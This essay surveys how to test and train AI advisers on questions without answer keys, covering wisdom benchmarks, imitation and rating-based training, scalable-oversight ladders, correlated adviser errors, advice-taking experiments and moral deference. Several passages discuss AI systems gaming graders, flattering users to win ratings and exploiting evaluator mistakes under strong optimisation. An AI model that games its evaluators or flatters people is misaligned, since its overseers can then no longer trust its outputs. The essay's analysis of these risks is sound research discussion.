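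These results are impressive, but they come from tests with answer keys. Johnson and colleagues note that models do well at judging relatively unambiguous situations, but argue that people need wisdom mainly for intractable problems. A model that always chooses the most tactful reply to an upset colleague could still give the official bad advice.

*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) uses a questionnaire to score models from 0 to 100 on five virtues. Practical wisdom had the highest average, 90.4, with Meta's Llama models scoring 87.4 and OpenAI's GPT models 92.3. Nearly every model did well, which is more likely because the questionnaire is easy to pass than because all the models are wise, since leading models had a lot of trouble with the office work at Epoch AI that called for judgement.

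Self-rating tests are even easier to pass. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) has models rate themselves on a 20-item measure of self-reflection that psychologists designed for people. Models are trained on many descriptions of thoughtful people, so a model can describe itself as thoughtful whether or not it ever checks its own thinking.

Fluent answers are also a problem for tests in which raters score what a model writes. A person who mentions other people's interests unprompted when facing a hard problem probably considers them in daily life too, because few people practise sounding wise. Training gives language models a lot of practice at it, so a model can mention uncertainty and other points of view in every answer, even when they don't affect its advice.

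A better test would check whether these considerations change the advice when they should. Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes one in which the model advises on a case while the facts change, and only some of the changes are good reasons to reconsider. Suppose the official's assistant recommends suspending the agent and preserving its stored state. The assistant should reconsider if she then learns that the suspension would erase the agent's memories, but not if the owner just repeats the same objection more forcefully.

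In Piran's scheme, human raters score each answer from 0 to 4 on seven criteria. A model that mentions a consideration but doesn't let it affect the decision gets only 1 for it. Cautious wording and long lists of affected people earn no points by themselves, and a model gets no credit for standing firm if its original advice was bad. A model that should have asked a question before giving advice fails that stage even if the advice turns out to be right.

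Piran proposes that a panel of two specialists, two representatives of the people affected and two ethical or institutional reviewers decide which advice is acceptable before any model takes the test. If reasonable people would reach different verdicts on a case, the panel writes several sets of acceptable answers and scores the model separately on each. Those sets might cover almost every possible answer to the question of whether the agent has interests, but the test could still detect when an assistant fails to mention reversible suspension. Piran has not yet validated the test and doesn't know whether its scores would predict good decisions better than ordinary ability tests do.

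## How to train and check thinking that has no answer key

Piran's test could show that the Delaware official's assistant overlooks reversible suspension, but it wouldn't produce a better assistant. Training one requires a target, and without known answers the developer has to use a substitute, such as the opinions of wise people or the quality of an argument.

### Four ways to build a wise adviser

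In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong compares four methods. He calls his assessments "hot-takes", so they are more useful as a list of what might go wrong than as a ranking.

He prefers imitation. Developers train a model on ordinary text, then on careful writing such as published philosophy, and then make a separate version for each person they consider wise. The version based on a retired judge, for example, learns to predict what she would say. This assumes that developers can identify wise people and that their wisdom shows in their words. The main attraction is that developers can check the result. It might take years to find out whether some advice was wise, but they can ask the judge today whether she would have given it. They can also collect her answers to questions where the model's predictions are uncertain. If she is dead, they can withhold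 some of her writings during training and test whether the model predicts them.

Leong expects imitation to work well in unfamiliar situations, because choosing a person to copy also means choosing her way of dealing with the unfamiliar. This is true only if the model learns how she thinks and not just what she usually concludes. The judge might take months to change her mind about machine consciousness, and her writings would contain little of her thinking during that time, which is Dai's problem of the hidden state. In a discussion of *Finding the wisdom to build safe AI*, one participant also worried that training might aim at what people think a wise person would say. The danger is greatest with historical figures, who can't correct their imitators. Leong suggests training a separate version for each major interpretation of such a figure's work.

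The usual, more direct way to train a model is to have people write sample answers and rate the model's attempts. This assumes that raters can recognize wise advice. Leong considers the method powerful and easy to carry out, but especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Raters score advice long before its consequences are known. Users often reveal their opinions in how they phrase a question, so a model can earn good ratings by agreeing with them.

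Raters may also approve of a sentence because they read it differently from the user. If the assistant tells the official to "preserve the agent", a rater might take this to mean saving its stored state, which is sensible, while the official takes it to mean leaving the agent running. Combining the scores of many raters causes another problem, because principles that are wise within one outlook can be foolish when mixed with those of another. In Leong's example, Warren Buffett may give good advice on becoming rich and the Dalai Lama on spiritual growth, but a person who follows half of each man's advice might achieve neither.

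A third method is to work out what wisdom is and build a system on those principles. Leong doubts anyone could finish the first step even in fifty years, because each generation of researchers would find large blind spots in the previous generation's work. The disagreements among Laine, Ruthenis, Delaney and Johnson's group suggest he is right. Unless developers can insert the principles directly into a model, people will also have to rate how well it follows them, which brings back the problems with ratings.

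In the most modest method, the model only chooses which maxims and anecdotes to show from a fixed collection, and it learns from users' ratings of past choices. Such a model has fewer ways to mislead people than one that writes freely, although it could still pick the maxims that flatter them. The method relies on users to apply general sayings to their own cases, which is often the hard part. If the official received two conflicting proverbs, she would be no closer to a ruling.

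Linh Chi Nguyen wrote in the judges' comments published by AI Impacts that this overview was more valuable than Leong's case for imitation, which Nguyen did not find convincing. Imitation has the clearest check of the four, but the check only tests whether the copy is accurate. The official would still need a reason to think the retired judge is right about AI agents.

### Grading the reasoning

A developer could train a model by rewarding good arguments, whoever makes them, instead of choosing a person to trust. The ratings that Cooper and colleagues collected could guide this training. The researchers think people judge an argument more easily when they know what each side has already said. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob objects that the theory fails when the amount of good is infinite. If Alice has already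 limited her theory to finite cases, Bob's objection is almost irrelevant, and people can agree on this whether or not they are utilitarians.

The plan also assumes that evaluating arguments helps people reach better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues support this by pointing out that people usually reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments. But there may be excellent arguments on both sides of the official's question, and a model trained on the ratings could learn to reject bad arguments without learning how to weigh the good ones against each other. The ratings are also useful for checking whether other kinds of training change a model's judgement of arguments. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) does this by comparing models' ratings of the critiques before and after training, using the same instructions each time.

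Another proposal, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, is to grade how AI agents handle evidence. Developers would give the agents research questions and score them on how they update their views and whether they identify the important uncertainties. Because graders might reward agents for agreeing with them, developers would choose topics on which the graders have no preconceptions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether guns should be legal. The scheme therefore relies on habits learned from neutral questions carrying over to contested ones, such as the official's.

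In *Should we just be building more datasets?*, Gabriel Recchia proposes collecting examples of the skills that help people avoid large errors, such as noticing arguments that mislead by leaving things out and noticing harmful side effects. For example, a business plan that includes buying a large quantity of a rare mineral might sound reasonable to someone who doesn't realise that this is nearly the world's whole supply and that certain cancer treatments depend on it.

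Recchia also wants models to recognise that an argument has gone wrong, even if they can't find the mistake. For example, a student who solves an equation for *x* can put her answer back in, and if the two sides don't match, she knows there is a mistake but not where. To collect harder cases, a developer could take arguments known to be correct and ask a model to add subtle errors, so that they seem to support a false conclusion. The developer would then keep the arguments that fool the model and train it on successful ways of detecting that something is wrong.

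The approach assumes that spotting errors is a general skill. Recchia warns that a model might become very good at it in mathematics and logic but remain poor in philosophy or economics. He thinks researchers should find out whether this happens before they rely on models to criticise their own work. He also worries that some of the data might improve a model's general planning ability, which could add to the risks from AI.

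*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on flawed solutions in which experts had marked the errors. The subjects included medicine, mathematics, coding and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar, but not philosophy. On difficult medical questions, the best model correctly described the error in 80% of the flawed answers, compared with 34% for a single clinician. However, a model could be good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones and still be poor at explaining the flaw. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling them apart but worse at explaining the flaws. A developer who trained an adviser only to accept or reject arguments might therefore get one that often gives the right verdict for the wrong reason.

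### Letting each generation grade the next

All these methods depend on human graders at some point, but AI systems may come to reason in ways that people can't follow. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" as a solution. Human philosophers would design tests, grade AI systems on them and keep modifying the systems until they were somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it. This is a form of scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided.

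Graders at every stage are supposed to reward skill, not agreement with their own views, but they may treat a wildly wrong conclusion, such as that the earth is flat, as a sign that the reasoning failed. This is reasonable for the shape of the earth but risky in ethics. A grader in 1700 might have treated the conclusion that women should vote as proof of bad reasoning. Fin Moorhouse interviewed the essay's author for Forethought, and they discussed how rejecting answers that seem "weird" could make a mediocre morality permanent. Moorhouse was also sceptical that systems can evaluate their successors as reliably as the plan requires.

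Small errors could accumulate over many generations. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of picking a successor that really is better and a 5% chance of picking one that only seems better. If these chances are independent, the probability of ten good choices in a row is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A later generation might notice and correct an earlier mistake, so the true outlook could be better. But if the mistake affected what the graders count as good reasoning, their successors would probably inherit it. The models in Epoch AI's office tests preferred their own output to better human work, which is not encouraging.

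The essay's ideal Kantian and ideal utilitarian are a problem for the ladder too, because graders who reward only skill couldn't choose between them. In reply, the essay compares philosophy with biology, where anyone competent enough can see that the theory of evolution is true. Perhaps enough philosophical competence would make the right moral theory equally clear. But biologists could check their ideas against fossils and the distribution of species, while the ladder's graders can check their judgments only against those of other graders.

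### Choosing methods that work elsewhere

Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for forming beliefs. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. Developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the uncheckable questions to whichever system did best.

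The assumption is that good ways of reasoning are good in every subject. This is true of some, since a system that ignores evidence or contradicts itself will do badly anywhere. But philosophers disagree about others, such as how much to trust a strong intuition that conflicts with an elegant principle. Suppose two systems forecast elections equally well, but one accepts using pigs in medical experiments and the other doesn't. Their forecasting scores give developers no reason to prefer either. The essay acknowledges that success in checkable fields might mostly require simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions.

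Even among checkable subjects, the best method in one may not be the best in another. Recchia and colleagues found that o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 ranked in opposite orders at identifying errors in coding and in scientific reasoning. This is only indirect evidence, because the models differ in much more than their rules for forming beliefs. Still, it suggests that Shulman's plan would work better for eliminating bad methods than for choosing among good ones.

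### Questions with withheld answers

Developers could also test a method on questions that have answers the system and its users haven't seen. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes one design. Researchers choose tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems can't. Non-specialists then try to get good answers with an AI system's help, and the researchers check those answers against the specialists' knowledge. In an early version using exam questions and reading comprehension, people who could talk with a model did better than people or the model alone.

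No specialist knows the answer to the official's question, but later events sometimes reveal it. A developer can train a model only on text written before a certain date, ask it what will happen next, and compare its forecasts with what did happen. Carlsmith suggests grading old forecasts to evaluate work on the future, and testing arguments about AI safety on systems that couldn't do much harm if the arguments were wrong.

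He thinks philosophy never supplies this kind of feedback, but a developer could try something similar, for example by training a model on text written before Gettier's counterexamples of 1963 and asking it whether knowledge is justified true belief. It would be impressive if the model came up with a case like the stopped clock, because most philosophers later accepted that kind of objection.

Such a test has several weaknesses. The developer would have to remove every later text that was misdated in the training data. He would also be treating later agreement among philosophers as the truth, which it may not be. And the questions that philosophers have settled are probably easier than the ones they haven't. If Dai is right that a subject leaves philosophy once people have a method for it, most settled questions will be ones that a method could answer, and a model could do well on all of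 them but still be useless on machine consciousness.

### Is judging philosophy easier than doing it?

Most of these proposals rely on people, or AI systems, being able to recognize better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher whose work many readers can recognize as excellent though they could never have written it. Carlsmith also relies on this gap between evaluating work and producing it, and recommends training on the judgements of the best human evaluators before trying to go beyond them.

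The gap is widest in fields with other ways of checking. Carlsmith's example is relativity, which required a huge conceptual leap from Einstein but which other physicists could evaluate with mathematics and observations. He adds that people have a worse record of evaluating work in philosophy and futurism than in sciences such as biology and physics.

The Parfit example is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even readers who reject Parfit's conclusions admire his books, so they are recognising his skill. If AI graders did the same, the ladder would produce increasingly skilful philosophers who might still be wrong.

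Whether judging philosophy is easier than producing it also depends on what the judge has to decide. Gettier's counterexamples took philosophers a long time to find, but a student can understand the stopped-clock example in a minute. To accept a theory of knowledge, however, she would have to be confident that no such counterexample exists. The only way to gain that confidence is to look for one, which is just as hard as producing philosophy because it is the same work. People can therefore judge an objection much more easily than they can judge whether a position will survive all objections. The official can more easily check an adviser's claim that her argument has a flaw than its claim that the agent has no interests.

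The coding part of *FindTheFlaws* suggests another difficulty, which is that faulty reasoning is harder to spot when it reaches the right verdict. Models read arguments about whether a program was correct and had to describe what was wrong with the arguments. The best model succeeded 77% of the time overall, but only 40% when the argument reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. Human programmers managed 60% and 26%. Some of these cases may have been ambiguous, since the experts often disagreed. But readers seem to find mistakes more easily when they can tell that the verdict is wrong, because they know to look for one. In philosophy they don't know which verdicts are wrong, so they are likely to go by their own opinions and search hardest for faults in arguments they already dislike.

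### When a system searches for the judge's mistakes

Replying to Carlsmith, Dai objected that human evaluations don't seem safe under "superhuman optimization power". His point is that a judge who is reliable on ordinary work may fail when a powerful system searches for whatever the judge will approve.

Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a sound new argument about machine consciousness. A grader gives every such draft top marks, but also mistakenly gives them to one bad draft in 1,000. A single bad draft will almost certainly not get top marks. But if a system writes 100,000 drafts and keeps only those with top marks, it will keep about 10 good ones and 100 bad ones. About nine in ten of the drafts it keeps are bad, even though the grader is wrong about only 0.1% of all drafts. Training makes this worse, because it teaches the system to write more of whatever scored well.

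Carlsmith's essay, published before Dai's comment, offers several partial answers, one of which is that people's concepts only need to withstand the pressure a system actually puts on them. For example, a system that treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour will find fewer strange loopholes than one that tries to be as honest as possible. This is reassuring about how a system behaves in use, but it helps less with training, which is itself a search for high scores.

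Carlsmith also recommends looking at how a system reached its answer. Researchers are developing tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, which might reveal that it chose an argument because graders would like it. Researchers could also let systems reflect on and revise their own principles in a contained setting, and study where this leads. If such methods work, a persuasive essay alone wouldn't earn a high score.

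The remaining answer, from Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is to first automate the safety research that developers can check with experiments or formal methods, then use it to build better ways of evaluating the rest, including philosophy. Carlsmith doesn't think people have to solve the deepest questions now, as long as the systems they build are safe enough to help later. Manipulation is again the exception and can't wait, because even the systems that help with this research will be in a position to manipulate the people they work with.

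Dai is still not convinced that the tools will arrive in time. He describes the public results of scalable oversight as underwhelming so far and expects the methods to have particular difficulty with philosophy, where human feedback is slow and expensive and there is no final authority. He later thought of a narrow way out, in which AI systems that were better than people at most things might realise that they were bad at philosophy, understand why this was dangerous and support a pause. He expects AI systems to lack this insight by default but thinks it may be easier to teach than philosophy itself.

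The disagreement is largely about timing. Carlsmith's plan could succeed if better methods of evaluation arrive before systems become good at exploiting the old ones. Neither man can measure which will come first. Until someone can, a developer can at least limit how strongly a system optimizes for a judge's approval, for instance by training it less on ratings of philosophical answers, though this would make the system somewhat less capable.

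### What agreement among advisers is worth

Several of these proposals use agreement as an extra check. Leong would consult several imitated advisers, and Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AI systems on questions where very different methods lead to the same answer. Suppose the official asks three assistants whether the agent has interests, and all three say no. How much more confident should she be than if she had asked one?

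Assume that each assistant is right 80% of the time on such yes-or-no questions, and that she started out thinking yes and no equally likely. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The probability that an answer they agree on is right is therefore

0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 0.985

If the assistants share all their errors, the second and third only repeat the first, so the probability stays at 0.80 and her risk of being misled is 20% instead of 1.5%.

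Real advisers are probably in between. As a rough model, suppose all three take their answer from the same source, which is right 80% of the time, on some fraction of questions, and answer independently on the rest.

| Questions answered from a shared source | Chance that all three agree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.985 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.952 |
| 50% | 76% | 0.863 |
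| All | 100% | 0.80 |

Even a little sharing makes agreement much less reliable. When advisers rely on a shared source for only one question in ten, the chance that an agreed answer is wrong rises from 1.5% to 4.8%. Adding more advisers doesn't help. With 30 advisers and the same rate of sharing, a unanimous answer is right only about 80% of the time. Thirty independent advisers would hardly ever all agree, so when 30 advisers do, they have almost certainly used the shared source.

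Language models may make the same mistakes because developers train them on overlapping collections of text, often use similar methods to reward good answers, and sometimes train one model on the output of another. If most writing about machine consciousness contains the same mistake, models from three companies could all repeat it. Imitations of three different philosophers could too, if they share an underlying model. The systems in Shulman's plan would reason by different rules, which should make their errors less alike, but they might still have learned the same intuitions from the same books.

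A developer can measure how often models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. This is much harder on conceptual questions, because models that nearly always agree might be very accurate or might share their errors. The measurements from checkable questions may not apply to conceptual ones either, since models could make independent mistakes in arithmetic but all overlook the same thing about consciousness.

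The official would therefore learn more from a second adviser with different sources than from several that resemble the first. Even similar advisers can help her when one says yes and another says no, because she then knows at least one of them is wrong. She could then ask each to answer the other's best argument, since the objections they raise are easier for her to judge than a verdict.

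## When advice leads people to choose better

Even if developers solve these problems and the Delaware official's assistant starts giving excellent advice, her ruling will improve only if she uses the advice well. Cotton-Barratt takes this for granted in arguing that people choose better when they have advice based on deep, wise thinking. Psychologists have tested a similar claim since the 1990s, mostly with human advisers.

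### The judge-adviser experiment

In the standard experiment, a participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees someone else's estimate and may revise her own. Psychologists call her the judge and the other person the adviser. They measure how far the advice moved her:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it.

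Suppose the true distance is 140 kilometres, she first guesses 100, and the adviser says 160. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.3, she moves up by 18 to 118 and is wrong by 22. If she weights the two guesses equally, she ends at 130 and is wrong by 10. That is closer than both her first guess, which was wrong by 40, and the adviser's, which was wrong by 20.

Averaging works so well here because one guess is too low and the other too high, so the errors partly cancel. If the adviser had said 120, the average would have been 110, which is better than her guess but worse than the adviser's.

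People usually move less than halfway from their initial estimate toward the advice they receive. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 39% of the way on average (a weight of 0.39). The true figure may be lower, because their checks suggested that studies finding little use of advice were less likely to be published.

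An average of 0.39 is possible even if nobody moves 39% of the way, for example if 22% of people ignore the advice and everyone else goes exactly halfway. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated rejection, compromise and complete adoption in more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people rejected the advice outright more often than they compromised. People seldom adopted it completely.

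### What underweighting costs

Whether 0.39 is too low depends on how good the adviser is. Let *a* be the participant's typical error, *b* the adviser's, and *w* the weight she gives the advice. If their errors are independent and neither person tends to guess too high or too low, her typical error after taking the advice is

√((1 − w)²a² + w²b²)

The table gives the result for a participant whose own typical error is 20.

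| Weight of advice | Adviser's typical error is 10 | Adviser's typical error is 20 | Adviser's typical error is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.39 | 12.8 | 14.5 | 26.4 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 14.1 | 31.6 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 16.5 | 48.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

When an adviser is as good as the person advised, moving 39% of the way toward the advice instead of 50% barely reduces accuracy. People lose much more accuracy when they treat good and bad advisers alike.

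Under the same formula, averaging beats picking the better person whenever the worse person's typical error is less than √3 (about 1.7) times the better person's. A participant who tries to pick the better person may also pick the wrong one.

If a person has even a rough idea whether she or her adviser is more accurate, she can do better than either of them alone by giving the more accurate one more weight. When the adviser's typical error is half her own, putting any weight between 0.6 and 1 on the advice gives a better result than adopting it outright. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, found that even imperfect weighting beats averaging, and beats choosing one person's judgment by a wider margin, over a sizeable range of differences in ability.

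All this depends on independent errors, just as it does when the official consults several assistants.

### Why people hold back, and when advice harms them

People may underweight advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. This explanation fits the finding that they take more advice when a question is hard or when they think they know little about it. They may also fear bad advice more than they value the chance of good advice, and so treat an unknown adviser almost like a poor one. A third possible reason is that they want to feel independent.

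*Receiving other people's advice*, one of the founding studies, found that more knowledgeable participants discounted advice more. Some of this discounting is reasonable, since a person who makes smaller errors than her adviser should give her own estimate more weight than the advice. But it is a mistake to do this without evidence that she is more accurate.

Participants mostly go by how the adviser is described. Bailey's group found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.32 when researchers described the adviser in ways that suggested poor advice, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Once the group accounted for these descriptions, the accuracy of the advice did not predict how much people used it.

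So a flattering description can make advice harmful. By the formula above, a participant who gives the advice a weight of 0.48 does worse on average than she would alone once the adviser's typical error exceeds about 1.8 times hers. With a weight of 0.32, the threshold rises to about 2.3 times. Giving advice less weight wastes some good advice, but it also helps protect people who can't tell good advisers from bad.

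The official has another reason to be careful, because people seem to rely most on advisers of unknown quality when mistakes are hardest to find. When participants knew nothing about an adviser's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, but 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings and stock forecasts. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people may think matters of opinion are settled by a group, or may doubt their own knowledge more on such questions.

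These experiments support the premise about advice fairly well for numerical estimates and much less well for decisions like the official's. In 111 of the 129 datasets, participants and advisers communicated only by computer, usually as strangers exchanging a number. The meta-analysis excluded choices between different kinds of options, which people often can't average. For example, a surgeon whose colleagues disagree about whether to operate can't average their recommendations. The official's best compromise, a reversible suspension, isn't an average of two rulings either, so she would have to think of it herself or hear it from an adviser.

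### Wiser about other people's problems

An adviser may also help because the problem is not their own. King Solomon was famous for the judgements he gave others but managed his own life badly, and psychologists call this pattern Solomon's paradox. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) tested it in three experiments with 693 people.

The 104 participants in their first experiment were students in romantic relationships. A random half imagined that their partner had admitted sleeping with a close friend of theirs. The others imagined this happening to their best friend. All thought about how the relationship would develop, then answered questions about their reasoning. The researchers scored how much more information they wanted, how far they looked for a compromise, how much they considered other people's perspectives, and how many possible futures they saw.

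Students who thought about their friend scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who thought about themselves, a very large difference for a psychology experiment. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student in the friend group did better than about 86% of the other group.

In the second experiment, with 120 students, some participants thought about their own problem using their own name and "he" or "she" instead of "I". Their scores rose to about the level of those who thought about a friend's problem. The remaining gap wasn't statistically significant, but with roughly 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Stepping back this way made no difference when the problem was a friend's. The third experiment compared adults aged 20 to 40 with adults aged 60 to 80 and found the same pattern in both groups.

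Other researchers have since observed the same difference. According to PsyPost's *New study examines the psychological mechanisms underlying Solomon's paradox*, Wentao Xu and colleagues asked 399 online participants to think about a troubled relationship, either their own or someone else's. Xu's team thinks mood may help explain why the two groups reasoned differently.

The scores describe how people reason, but they may not show who chooses well. Someone whose partner has been unfaithful might be right to leave without looking for a compromise. People also know less about a friend's relationship than about their own, so they may ask for more information about it simply because they have less.

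Even so, the results suggest a way an adviser can help without knowing more than the person it advises. The official may worry that everyone will blame her if the agent does further damage. Her assistant could ask her to describe the case as if it belonged to a colleague in another state, and to say what that colleague should do. If her answer changes, she learns that her own position was affecting her judgement.

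### A right answer and an understood one

When a participant estimates the distance between two cities, it hardly matters whether she knows why the adviser's number is better. She may still learn something that helps with her next estimate. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) call this a neglected advantage of taking advice. For moral questions, some philosophers think understanding the answer matters as much as having it.

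The philosopher Alison Hills describes this understanding as a set of abilities. As Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains it, a person who understands why a moral claim *p* is true knows that some reason *q* makes it true. She can also, in the right circumstances:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p* is true;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p* is true, or probably true;
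4. draw the right conclusion from a similar reason in a similar case;
5. give *q* as the explanation when she hears that *p* is true;
6. give the right explanation in a similar case.

Suppose an assistant tells an official that she may suspend an agent because she can later restore it exactly as it was. She can repeat both the conclusion and the reason to her committee. A month later she faces another agent, whose memories a suspension would erase. If she understood the first ruling, she will see that the old reason doesn't apply, but if she only remembers that suspension was permissible, she may get this case badly wrong.

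Hills compares these abilities to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which people learn more by practice than by being told. That makes understanding especially valuable in the unfamiliar situations that concern Cotton-Barratt.

### Should people defer on moral questions?

Deference means accepting a conclusion because an adviser holds it, without grasping the reasons. It is normal in most subjects. If a friend who knows geography says that Tartu is in Estonia, nobody objects when Luc believes her. It seems odder if John decides that eating meat is permissible only because a friend told him so. The philosopher Sarah McGrath built a puzzle on this contrast in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets it out roughly as follows:

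1. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, some people are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them shouldn't seem suspicious.
3. It does seem suspicious.
4. So there are no such facts.

McGrath wanted to show how formidable the puzzle is, and didn't offer it as a proof. She doesn't simply oppose deference. According to Phillips's (2020) review of her book *Moral Knowledge*, she works from the hypothesis that people can gain moral knowledge in all the ways they gain ordinary factual knowledge, including by learning from others.

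The third premise covers fewer cases than it seems to. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible can ask an expert which charity does that, because that is a question of fact. A teacher who is angry with a student can ask a less biased colleague to suggest a fair grade. People are suspicious only of pure deference, where the adviser has no such advantage in facts or clear-headedness. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that they are suspicious then because John is deferring to somebody no better placed than he is. If that is right, the puzzle gives no reason to doubt that there are moral facts, and deferring to a real expert might be fine.

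Much of what the official needs from her assistant is impure in this sense. If the assistant is reliable, she can defer to it on the technical question of whether a suspension keeps the agent's memories and the legal question of whether state law allows the suspension. She still has to decide how much weight to give the possibility that the agent has interests, and it is unclear whether the assistant is an expert on that question, a peer or neither.

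Hills's case against pure deference doesn't rely on doubts about experts. It runs:

1. An action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. She can do that only if she grasps those reasons.
3. A person who relies on a bare moral verdict doesn't grasp them.
4. So her action lacks moral worth, even if it is right.

The first premise comes from Kant's comparison of two shopkeepers who give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He means well, but he isn't responding to whatever makes cheating wrong.

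Julia Markovits disputes the second premise. A patient who takes a medicine because his doctor recommends it has a good reason to take it, even if he can't explain how it works. Perhaps a trusted person's moral verdict is a good reason in the same way. Hills replies that this view can't easily account for the difference between the doctor, who has the expertise, and the patient, who lacks it. But that difference doesn't show that the patient did anything wrong by trusting the doctor.

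The larger difficulty is getting from the conclusion to advice about what to do. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, accepts that testimony provides at best knowledge and not understanding, but points out that this makes testimony less than ideal, not necessarily bad. Someone who ignores a reliable verdict loses the knowledge without gaining understanding.

Hills concedes much of this. A temperate person would have one glass of wine and stop, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to imitate her. Similarly, some people do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks Peter should accept the judgment of the women he knows when they call a man sexist, even if he can't see why.

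David Enoch makes the positive case in *A defense of moral deference* (2014). His argument, as *Moral Deference* summarises it, connects deference with risk:

1. Other things being equal, people are morally required to minimise their risk of doing wrong.
2. Sometimes another person is more likely to be right about a moral question.
3. Deferring to that person then reduces the risk.
4. So people are sometimes morally required to defer.

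Suppose the official would reach the right ruling 70% of the time by herself and her adviser would reach it 85% of the time. Deferring would cut her risk of a wrong ruling from 30% to 15%. If a wrong ruling harms taxpayers, or an agent that can suffer, she doubles their risk of harm by thinking for herself. Her own moral worth seems a weak reason to do that, so Enoch's argument seems stronger than Hills's when mistakes harm others.

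Enoch agrees that deference is "fishy" and offers an explanation. A good friend visits someone in hospital because the patient is lonely, not because visiting is on a list of right actions. People who defer can seem to care about doing right in the abstract and not about the person they are helping. Enoch thinks this is part of a wider unease about opaque evidence, meaning evidence that an act is wrong which doesn't show why it is wrong. Paulina Sliwa, who also defends moral testimony, thinks there is nothing fishy to explain. Hills reports Sliwa's view that some of the standard examples feel wrong only because they involve adults who don't know basic things, such as whether to help people in need. On this view, their ignorance is troubling, but asking someone is a sensible way to remedy it.

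The second premise of Enoch's argument is the hardest to apply. McGrath (2023) accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by deferring to others, but notes that they usually need moral judgement of their own to work out who is reliable on moral questions. Hills answers a similar worry by saying that a person needs only someone with the right experience for the question at hand, and that widespread moral disagreement is as much a reason to doubt one's own judgement as anyone else's. That is a fair reply when the adviser is a friend whose conduct the official has watched for years, but she doesn't know her assistant in that way, and nobody could have given her the figure of 85%.

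A better adviser would make the choice less stark. Hills doesn't object to advice that a person assesses critically, since talking a problem through uses moral understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can itself be a source of understanding when speaker and listener cooperate. An assistant could explain why a reversible suspension is acceptable, then describe an agent whose memories would be lost and ask the official for her ruling. This would take about a minute and would test the fourth of Hills's abilities.

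### The 2027 STOC rules

The dispute among philosophers over AI-written work is partly about the value of understanding. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman complains about colleagues who think research is for accumulating truths. One reader replied that even if philosophy aims at truths, what philosophers gain from working something out themselves may outweigh getting results faster.

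In theoretical computer science it is easier to separate understanding from being right, since a proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether its author understands it. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) says that papers done almost entirely by AI, and as good as those at major conferences, are becoming more frequent.

STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for its June 2027 meeting in response. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers expected more submissions, more mediocre papers, and talks by speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

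Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use. Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author appears on screen to explain the result. Submissions rose despite the limit. The previous two meetings drew about 800 each, while the public list for 2027 has 1,665 STOC papers, slightly above the range the organisers had thought reasonable to expect.

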